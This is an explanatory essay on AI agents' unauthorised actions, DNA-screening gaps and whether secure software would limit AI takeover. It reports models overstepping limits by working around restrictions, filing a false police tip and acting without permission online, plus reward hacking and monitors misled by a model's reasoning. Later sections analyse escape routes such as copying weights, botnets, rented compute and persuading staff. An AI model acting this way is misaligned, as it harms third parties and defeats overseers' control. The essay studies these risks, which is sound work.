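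A training decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had prepared exercises in which a task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it, which the company now regards as a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained copy a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

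### A form that anyone could fill in

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned about it from Anthropic nearly 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

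The model used a public form that worked as its designers intended, so there was no flaw to patch. The police could make such a form harder to use, for example by requiring proof of identity, but that would also put off witnesses who are afraid to give their names. The spam filter limited the harm in this case, but it might have missed a more convincing tip, and detectives could then have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

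Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and other cases into four kinds: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting at data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and judged their effects minimal. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

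The October cases involved no attack on the scale of the four earlier incidents, but they complicate Anthropic's September statement that the behaviour in those incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, the cases that Anthropic described in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Claude again got round obstacles, although nobody had told it to hack.

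Anthropic thought clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of these cases, but acknowledged that people give models vague tasks every day. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. This would have prevented the false tip, but a customer who wants an agent to book appointments or order supplies cannot do the same.

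### Security failure or bad judgement?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos gave the clearest version of the security reading in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written between the first and second waves of disclosures. He calls the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story, and says that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Even after Anthropic's September assessment, when public alarm about AI was growing, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to a test environment that had accidentally misled the models.

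This reading explains much of what happened. The serious break-ins at OpenAI and in Irregular's exercises happened in tests where the developers had turned off their usual safeguards, and in each case a barrier failed. Claude mostly got into its targets by simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords, that any owner could have prevented. Anthropic says the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. People can also act on this reading fastest, because they already know how to close a network connection.

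It works less well for a fifth case. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model was permitted to be online but not to do what it did there.

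The security reading also cannot explain why models differ so much when the barriers are the same. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran several of its models through it:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The simulated targets were equally easy to attack in every case, so the differences must come from the models. The percentages may be too high, because the system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true in this case.

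In another simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked it in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding cheating during training had made its research model more likely to cheat in the test. The simulation was much simpler than the real events, so it doesn't show that a Claude model would have behaved well in place of OpenAI's model.

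Both sides largely agree about the agent's motives. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also both want stronger isolation and better training. The two sides disagree about how much of the problem remains once the barriers have been repaired. Those who see the intrusion as a security failure think very little does, while others expect the model to try to get past the next obstacle too, so somebody has to make sure that every obstacle holds.

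A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two remedies work together. Suppose a developer runs a million tests, agents try to get out in one of every 1,000, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. That makes ten escapes, or one in every 100,000 tests. Making the barriers 100 times more reliable would reduce the rate to one in every ten million tests, and so would making the agents 100 times less likely to try. Doing both would reduce it to one in a billion.

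A public form, however, has no security barrier to strengthen. If an agent with internet access files a false report through such a form in one of every 1,000 tasks, a million tasks will produce 1,000 false reports, however secure the websites are. Only a change in the agent's behaviour, or a monitor that stops it before it submits the form, would reduce that number.

The calculation also wrongly treats the two remedies as independent. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so one successful attempt made the next ones easier. A more capable model will get through barriers that held against an older one. Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

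Making a company's models behave better protects everyone from bad decisions those models would otherwise make unprompted. Like the containment Huang proposed, it does not stop criminals who run open-weight models. Hugging Face would have needed to fix its security flaws even if OpenAI's agents had all refused to exploit them, because the next attacker might have been a person.

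## DNA screening: patching a biological safeguard

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether an order would produce a known toxin or part of a dangerous virus. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Science* that proteins redesigned by AI could pass these checks. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, also describes how they worked with suppliers on a fix. The group, led by researchers at Microsoft, handled its discovery much like a software vulnerability, so the case is a good test of whether hardening also works in biology.

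### What the screening missed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DNA carries the instructions for building the chain. A researcher who needs a protein can order the DNA for it and receive a vial within days. Most screening programs compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences and flag close matches. Early antivirus programs worked in much the same way and had a similar weakness, because malicious software could be rewritten to look different and still do the same damage.

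AI design tools can change much of a protein's chain while keeping its predicted shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. The researchers used freely available tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and proteins that help viruses infect people. They then ran the DNA sequences encoding these proteins through four screening programs, which flagged nearly all of the originals but missed many of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program caught only about 23% of the toxic variants.

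After most of the makers updated their programs, average detection rose to 72%. Many of the variants, though, probably would not work as toxins. Of those the researchers considered most likely to work, the updated programs caught about 97% and missed about 3%. Integrated DNA Technologies, a DNA supplier that took part, also gives the 97% figure.

Nobody knows whether any of that 3% would have harmed anyone, because the researchers relied on computer predictions and made none of the proteins. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig criticised this in heise online's *Study*. But it is hard to see how they could have tested the variants directly. Mozilla could confirm a suspected bug by running Firefox and watching it crash, but confirming that a redesigned toxin works means making a toxin. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026)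 describes a later laboratory study that used harmless proteins instead. Its results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated programs.

Ricin can kill people exposed to it, but it does not spread from person to person. Mass death would more likely come from a pathogen that does, and a single viral protein is not a complete virus. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in the screening than of a coming pandemic.

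### Two years of confidentiality

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began the work in 2023 while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington. In the first test, almost all the redesigned ricin sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told the researchers that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

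The researchers consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed the procedure that computer emergency response teams use for zero-days. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The researchers published only after suppliers had widely adopted the fixes, about two years after the discovery. Anthropic, by comparison, gives software vendors at most 135 days before it publishes a vulnerability.

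The long delay was easier to justify here than it would have been for PaperCut. A school cannot fix its print server until it hears about the flaw, but a DNA supplier updates its own screening program, so its customers have nothing to install. An attacker also does not automatically receive the old and new versions to compare.

The researchers held back the sensitive data and code even after publication. Scientists who want them apply to IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biological safety, and a committee reviews who they are and what they intend to do. Some of the people consulted had wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build on it. Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University told heise online that the study wrongly implied that scientists had ignored the problem, when they had been working on it for two or three years.

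### How far the comparison with software holds

Horvitz imagined screening programs receiving regular updates, as Windows does. A July 2026 follow-up shows what this might involve. The group tested the updated programs on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four performed well without further changes. Another missed too many dangerous pieces, and the last raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

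False alarms matter because malicious DNA orders are so rare. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that the number of people who had tried to produce malicious proteins was "close to zero", while cyber threats are constant. Suppose that one order in a million is malicious and a program wrongly flags one harmless order in 100. Staff would then have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms for every real threat. Diggans' remark also means that the updated programs have hardly ever faced a real attacker, so the 97% figure comes from tests.

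The comparison is weaker because some suppliers do not screen orders at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of orders went to such suppliers and attackers chose suppliers at random. Even if screening caught 97% of the dangerous orders it checked, 12.7% of all dangerous orders would get through, and raising the detection rate to 99% would only reduce this to 10.9%. Real attackers would not choose at random and could seek out suppliers that do not screen. A DNA supplier that neglects screening also endangers people with no connection to it, whereas a school that neglects its print server mostly endangers itself.

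Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or laws on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). Other governments hesitate because screening costs money and could put their companies at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* proposes a free automatic system to remove this objection. Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves, so that no supplier checks the order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers.

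The think tank IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. By comparison, more than 100 people contributed code to Firefox's fixes in a single month.

### Bodies cannot be updated

An updated screening program leaves people as vulnerable to a toxin or virus as before. In this respect, it is more like a firewall than a patch. Schneier and Raghavan recommend a firewall for industrial equipment that cannot be patched.

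A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch for the body. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. That was unusually fast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a typical drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Even after approval, factories have to make billions of doses, and someone has to inject each person.

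A pathogen also spreads while scientists develop a vaccine. Several governments have set a target of developing a vaccine against a new disease in 100 days. In that time, an outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every week would reach about 2 million. If isolation and masks slowed the doubling to once every four weeks, it would reach only about 1,200. Slowing the spread can therefore matter as much as developing the vaccine quickly, much as isolating a machine gives defenders more time to patch it.

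The costs favour the attacker too. A pathogen copies itself at no cost to the attacker, while defenders pay for each dose of vaccine. At an illustrative $10 a dose, two doses for everyone on Earth would cost about $160 billion, not counting the cost of giving the injections or closing schools and businesses in the meantime. In software, the costs favour the defender once a patch exists, because a vendor can copy it to a million machines for almost nothing.

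The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. This exceeds the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković used as a threshold for a global catastrophe. No cyberattack has come close to that threshold. The pandemic shows that a disease can do damage on this scale, though not how likely a deliberate pandemic is.

AI could help defenders here as well. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that designed proteins can help detect biological agents and could lead to new treatments, and some groups have already made proteins that bind to the viruses that cause influenza and COVID-19. Amodei thinks faster approval of medicines could strengthen biological defence.

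### What trials show about AI and novices

Screening matters more if AI enables more people to use the DNA they order. So far, the evidence from tests on a computer differs greatly from the evidence from laboratory work.

In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' (2026) *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult biology problems. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. But the models often did better alone than with the novices using them, so people with more practice might get more out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive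 information despite the models' safeguards.

The largest public laboratory trial was much more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual filters on dangerous biology, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

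The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

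The results of such trials also go out of date quickly. One co-author wrote for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the companies had already moved on from the models used in the trial.

### Is laboratory skill still the barrier?

Many sceptics think an attacker's main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to write down. Schoeder similarly says that deliberately producing dangerous proteins still takes a high level of expertise. The trial seems to support this view, since nearly all the novices failed despite having free access to a laboratory and its materials.

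*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines where participants with AI went wrong. In one task, they had to choose materials, a step that required only a computer. By the original count, only 12 of the 56 people who requested the right materials (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right materials and method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

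The higher figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, because the people who avoided the early mistakes may also have been more careful in the lab. But the reanalysis weakens the sceptics' reading of the trial. Part of the failure came from bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. No one has yet repeated the trial to see whether novices would now succeed more often.

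SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that did the reanalysis with the research institute RAND, has also challenged the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish manual skills, which take days or weeks to learn, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

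Unlike most students, though, the novices in the trial had no teachers. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, and most did not complete the core tasks with or without AI. This suggests that basic skills are hard to learn alone in a month. The result is weaker evidence about someone willing to spend a year, and it hardly applies to people who already have those degrees.

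Trained people may therefore matter more than novices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's safety tests, reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Results from other tests are less impressive. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%, even though an older model had already beaten most virologists at troubleshooting.

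GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now do some biological design work by themselves and let experts try far more designs than before. None of this measures what trained people could achieve in a laboratory with AI's help, and no public trial seems to have measured it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists, who already had the training that the novices lacked, had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

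### Amodei's warning

Amodei argues that AI will bring other risks after the cyber risks from models like Mythos Preview, and that "biological risks may soon follow". He wants independent testers to examine the most capable models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and wants the government to be able to block the release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk. The US government's model reviews under a June 2026 executive order don't cover biological weapons.

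The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview are a reason to take Amodei's comparison seriously. They came from general improvements rather than special training, and better scientific reasoning could help with biological weapons in the same unplanned way. But a model looking for software flaws can test thousands of guesses in a day by running the program. In biology, somebody usually has to do an experiment, wait for cells to grow and work out what went wrong. This slows down both an attacker and the model's own learning, at least until laboratories automate more of the work. Biological risk could therefore follow cyber risk, but more slowly than the comparison suggests.

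### Which attackers better screening stops

Better screening software is most useful against someone who has no other source of DNA and orders a known dangerous sequence, or a close variant of one, from a company that screens. This protection is valuable, especially if AI makes the later laboratory steps easier. Suppliers also need ordinary cybersecurity, because screening is useless if an intruder can switch it off.

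Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues expect screening based on similarity to become less effective as design tools improve. It would fail against working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, though current tools seem largely unable to make these. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes screening for what a sequence does, starting with toxins, but no supplier can yet use such a system for routine orders.

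A government with its own laboratories does not need to order DNA, so screening orders would not stop it. Drew Endy of Stanford University warned, in response to the *Science* study, that too much attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but states mostly have to be deterred. Screening also does little to stop a scientist who already works with a dangerous pathogen, and nothing to stop a virus that has begun to spread.

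## What would remain if all software were secure

DNA screening guards one step toward a biological attack. Secure software would guard many more steps, since attackers can misuse flaws in almost anything that contains a computer. Darmani's *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* asks how much safer the world would be if nearly all of those flaws were gone. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing the dangers of AI, before the 2026 models existed.

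Darmani, a computer scientist who works on programming tools, asks readers to suppose that important applications have almost no vulnerabilities left and that owners have upgraded the great majority of old software, including the code inside small devices. Readers may even assume that there are no attacks on hardware, such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents.

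Darmani expected an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as people, to gain power largely by hacking into other computers. Software flaws are not inevitable, because somebody introduces each one. Engineers had already built a few systems that were extremely hard to break into, such as the seL4 kernel.

One reply estimated that building all software this carefully would cost trillions of dollars a year, because each of the world's 30 million or so programmers would need five to ten times as long, while the failures it prevented cost only tens of billions. Machine-written proofs have since made such care much cheaper, so the thought experiment is less far-fetched, though nobody is close to proving the code in every router correct.

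### The replies to Darmani

The most detailed reply came from someone who had worked full-time in computer security for about 25 years, who argued that an AI looking for a way in would ignore the secure machines and attack the rest. If a hospital had secured 990 of its 1,000 machines, an intruder could still attack the other ten and use any passwords stored on them to get further into the network.

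Darmani answered that breaking into one application gives an attacker less and less control over everything else, because well-built systems have several layers of defence. The security specialist was unconvinced. Some layers only delay an intruder, which helps against a person who needs days to plan each step but not against software that needs minutes. Other layers are meant to stop an intruder completely, but they work only if at least one has no usable flaw. In the thought experiment, the secure machines meet that condition, so the objection is serious if a few old machines remain and much weaker if none do.

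Another reply was that security would hardly matter at any level of ability. An AI as good at hacking as the rest of humanity combined would get through any defence people could realistically install everywhere, and an AI that couldn't reach that level by itself probably wouldn't be lethal anyway. This partly rejects the premise that all software is secure, since even a brilliant hacker needs a flaw to exploit.

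A more persuasive reply concerned a hypothetical system that is better than people at language and code but worse at handling physical things. Hacking would be its greatest strength. Without it, the system would have to act in the physical world, where experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. The 2026 models fit this description fairly well. They can take over a simulated company network in hours but still depend on people for most physical work.

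Several people pointed out that an AI could target humans instead of computers. One concluded that containing a misaligned AGI would require much better cybersecurity, but that this would not be enough.

### Routes that need no flaw

The simplest way for an AI to get into a secure system is for the owner to give it access. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to manage its appointments and gives it access to patients' records, staff email and the purchasing account. If the agent then sends the records to the wrong people, the software has still worked as specified. The hospital could give the agent fewer permissions, and secure software would make those limits much harder to get round. But somebody still has to choose the limits, and each one makes the agent less useful. Developers face the same trade-off when they train models. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe says that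 models learn to solve real problems from realistic tasks, but that giving them more access during training makes the training less safe.

An AI could also talk people into helping it. If it asks 1,000 employees of a company for a password, and each has a 0.5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the company instead requires two particular managers to approve any dangerous action, and each has the same 0.5% chance of giving in, the chance that both do is one in 40,000. Organisations can therefore harden their procedures as well as their code. However, one in 40,000 is too optimistic if both managers get their advice from the same AI, since an argument that fools one will probably fool the other.

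An AI that couldn't persuade people to help it might be able to pay them. With some cryptocurrency, it could hire people online to rent an office, collect a parcel or plug in a device. None of them would need to know who was paying or what the others were doing. Secure software would make it harder for the AI to steal the money but not to earn it. This route is speculative, but it requires only services that people already sell to strangers.

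People may also hand over authority so gradually that nobody decides to do it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As people do less of the work, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors without breaking into anything, because it would already have permission to write the code.

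Anyone who wants to seize control of a government today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the state's work would reduce the number of people who have to agree. They also think people with privileged access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In both cases, the danger comes as much from the people who control an AI as from the AI itself, and secure software would also protect their control.

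Some physical dangers would remain. An AI that legitimately ran a factory or a fleet of robots could misuse them without hacking anything, and secure code would not help people infected with an engineered virus. Computers also give off physical signals, such as radio waves, that can reveal what they are doing, according to one reply to Darmani. A proof about code does not cover these signals. Causing harm by physical means is mostly slower than hacking, though, and a new factory is hard to hide.

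### Routes that security closes or narrows

Secure software would make it much harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* argues that protecting developers from theft reduces the risk that careless groups get powerful systems by hacking others. One of the replies to Darmani describes a scenario in which the leading company comes close to a dangerous level of ability and pauses to work on safety, but someone steals the unfinished system and launches it. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, gave a 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

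A model might also try to copy its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the copy would take a little over two hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, which would give people time to notice. This safeguard depends on secure software, because the cap is useful only if nobody can hack the machine that enforces it.

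Employees could still carry the weights out. The same reply to Darmani cites military research sites that have no outside connection and search people for USB sticks as they leave. AI companies would probably want something less intrusive. No such precaution applies to open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

Copied weights need computers to run on. Criminals get computing power by building botnets, networks of hijacked machines controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge. In March 2026, US, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). A camera could not run a large model, but an AI could use it to attack other machines.

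If those devices had no exploitable flaws, an AI would find it much harder to take them over. But a decade ago the Mirai botnet took over huge numbers of devices by trying 64 common combinations of username and password. Code without flaws would not have stopped it unless manufacturers had also stopped shipping cameras with the same password.

An AI could also rent computers. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an AI might arrange to run on a cloud-computing company's machines. Its original developer could then no longer switch it off.

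Renting computing power costs money, however. The successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network typically cost $10 or $11 an hour. At $11, running 1,000 such attacks around the clock would cost about $96 million a year, and a million would cost about $96 billion. Prices will fall, and an AI could start small. But an AI that pays leaves invoices and account records, and the cloud company can close its account. If all software were secure, an AI could still get computing power, but only from people who might ask questions.

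### A formula for the disagreement

An illustrative formula helps to show what the people in this debate disagree about:

reduction in risk = s × e × (1 − d)

Here *s* is the share of the risk that depends on software flaws, *e* is the part of that share that hardening blocks, and *d* is the part of the blocked risk that comes back by another route.

Suppose half of the risk depends on software flaws, hardening blocks 80% of that half, and a quarter of the blocked risk returns by another route. Hardening then reduces the total risk by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%. If only a tenth of the risk depends on software flaws and the other figures stay the same, the reduction is 6%.

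| Illustrative case | s | e | d | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Little of the risk runs through flaws | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Hardening is perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 37.5% |
| The AI switches routes easily | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4% |
| The AI is good at little except hacking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 65% |

Perfect hardening adds only 7.5 percentage points to the starting case. *s* and *d* matter far more, and the thought experiment does not determine either. Darmani, who expected an AGI to gain power mainly by hacking, would choose a high *s*. People who worry about persuasion would choose a low *s* or a high *d*, because an AI that failed to hack the hospital could phone the clerk instead. Nobody can measure either number, since no AI has yet caused a catastrophe.

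*d* probably rises with a system's ability. A system that can hack but can't persuade people or run a business has no other options when hacking fails, while one that is better than people at everything has many. If so, hardening software would be less effective against the systems people fear most than against models like today's.

The formula also treats the routes as separate, although a takeover might require several steps in a row. Suppose an AI had to copy its weights out, find computers to run on and then win over some officials. If hacking were the only way to do the first step, secure software would stop the whole plan and *s* would be close to 1, even though most of the later work was persuasion.

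The formula also leaves out the value of delay. According to one reply to Darmani, security never solves the problem of dangerous AI directly and always just gains time for something else. That time could still be very valuable if researchers used it to make AI systems safer.

### Buterin's well-defended world

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people could protect the other routes too. In July 2025 he published a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

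Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If AI can cure ageing by 2029, as the scenario supposes, other AIs should also be able to help people protect themselves. He expects developers to use AI to find all the important bugs before they release a program. He thinks some bugs would remain in unimportant software and where people cannot say exactly what they want, but not in the code that keeps intruders out of vital systems. As evidence, he cites a falling number of bugs per thousand lines in the best software, but the figures come from a ChatGPT research query, which is weak evidence.

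Buterin also makes an argument that does not depend on those figures. In the scenario, 100 million superintelligent AI copies think at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write code without serious flaws, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than in the scenario.

He wants people to have an AI that runs on their own device and checks what others tell them, to protect them from persuasion. Politicians, officials and programmers could get it first, since they make the decisions that matter most. He relies on cleaner air, early detection and stronger immunity to protect against engineered disease. He does not expect humans to win outright, but he thinks an AI in a strong position might not attack if there were a high chance that the attack would partly fail.

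Buterin himself says that all this depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without relying on the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He therefore thinks it dangerous for one company or country to get so far ahead that nobody else can build countermeasures.

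Kokotajlo agrees about that danger, but asks who would build the defences. In his scenario, the most capable AIs are all misaligned and end up working together, and weaker competitors have merged with the leaders or gone out of business. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds that if some defence could prevent a takeover, these AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo also doubts that secure computers would be enough. Even if nobody could hack France's power grid, he says, France would still have to beat the leading AI's army of robots and drones.

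The objection about sabotage is weaker for software than for most other defences. People who distrust an AI have to test its vaccine on humans, but they can use a small, independent proof checker to check its proof that a program meets a specification. Somebody still has to make sure the specification is right. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what it had proved. This is possible, but people could reduce the risk by building and testing the checkers now, before anyone has to rely on them against a superintelligence.

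Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggested a way to catch sabotage more generally. A company could ask its AI and a group of human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts had included, the company would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that managers who already trusted the AI would not act on the omission, because neglecting a good project rarely proves bad intent. Davidson himself doubted that a company would go to this much trouble.

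Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, doubts that people will build defences in time even when they could. He asked why, before chatbots began causing psychosis, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. Software security has a better record, since companies were paying people to look for flaws long before the 2026 models. But many of PaperCut's customers had not installed a defence that was available to them.

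How far ahead the leading AI gets also matters. Davidson thinks defenders could cope with being six months behind, because a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be decisive. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all AI research and nothing else slowed it down, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at today's pace, which helps to explain Kokotajlo's fear. The estimate rests on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration.

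The same paper supports Buterin more on software than on the rest of his plan. Cybersecurity defences could operate at the speed of AI and keep up with attacks. Many other defences depend on physical work, which AI cannot speed up as much.

### Amodei's forecast of a botnet

Dario Amodei expects serious danger much sooner than Buterin does. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. He was convinced partly by AI speeding up AI research and partly by the Hugging Face intrusion. He worries that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents, as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

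Damage on that scale would be at least 20 times NotPetya's and would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, though it might not involve mass death. Amodei said that such a swarm could exist between March and September 2027, but he did not predict that it would attack. The forecast also assumes that alignment does not improve by then.

His post on X announcing the essay had more than 70 million views within days, according to DoNews. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to slow down. *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Elon Musk backed the idea.

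Many security specialists were unimpressed. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called a malicious swarm of AI agents "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the idea and reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, said the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

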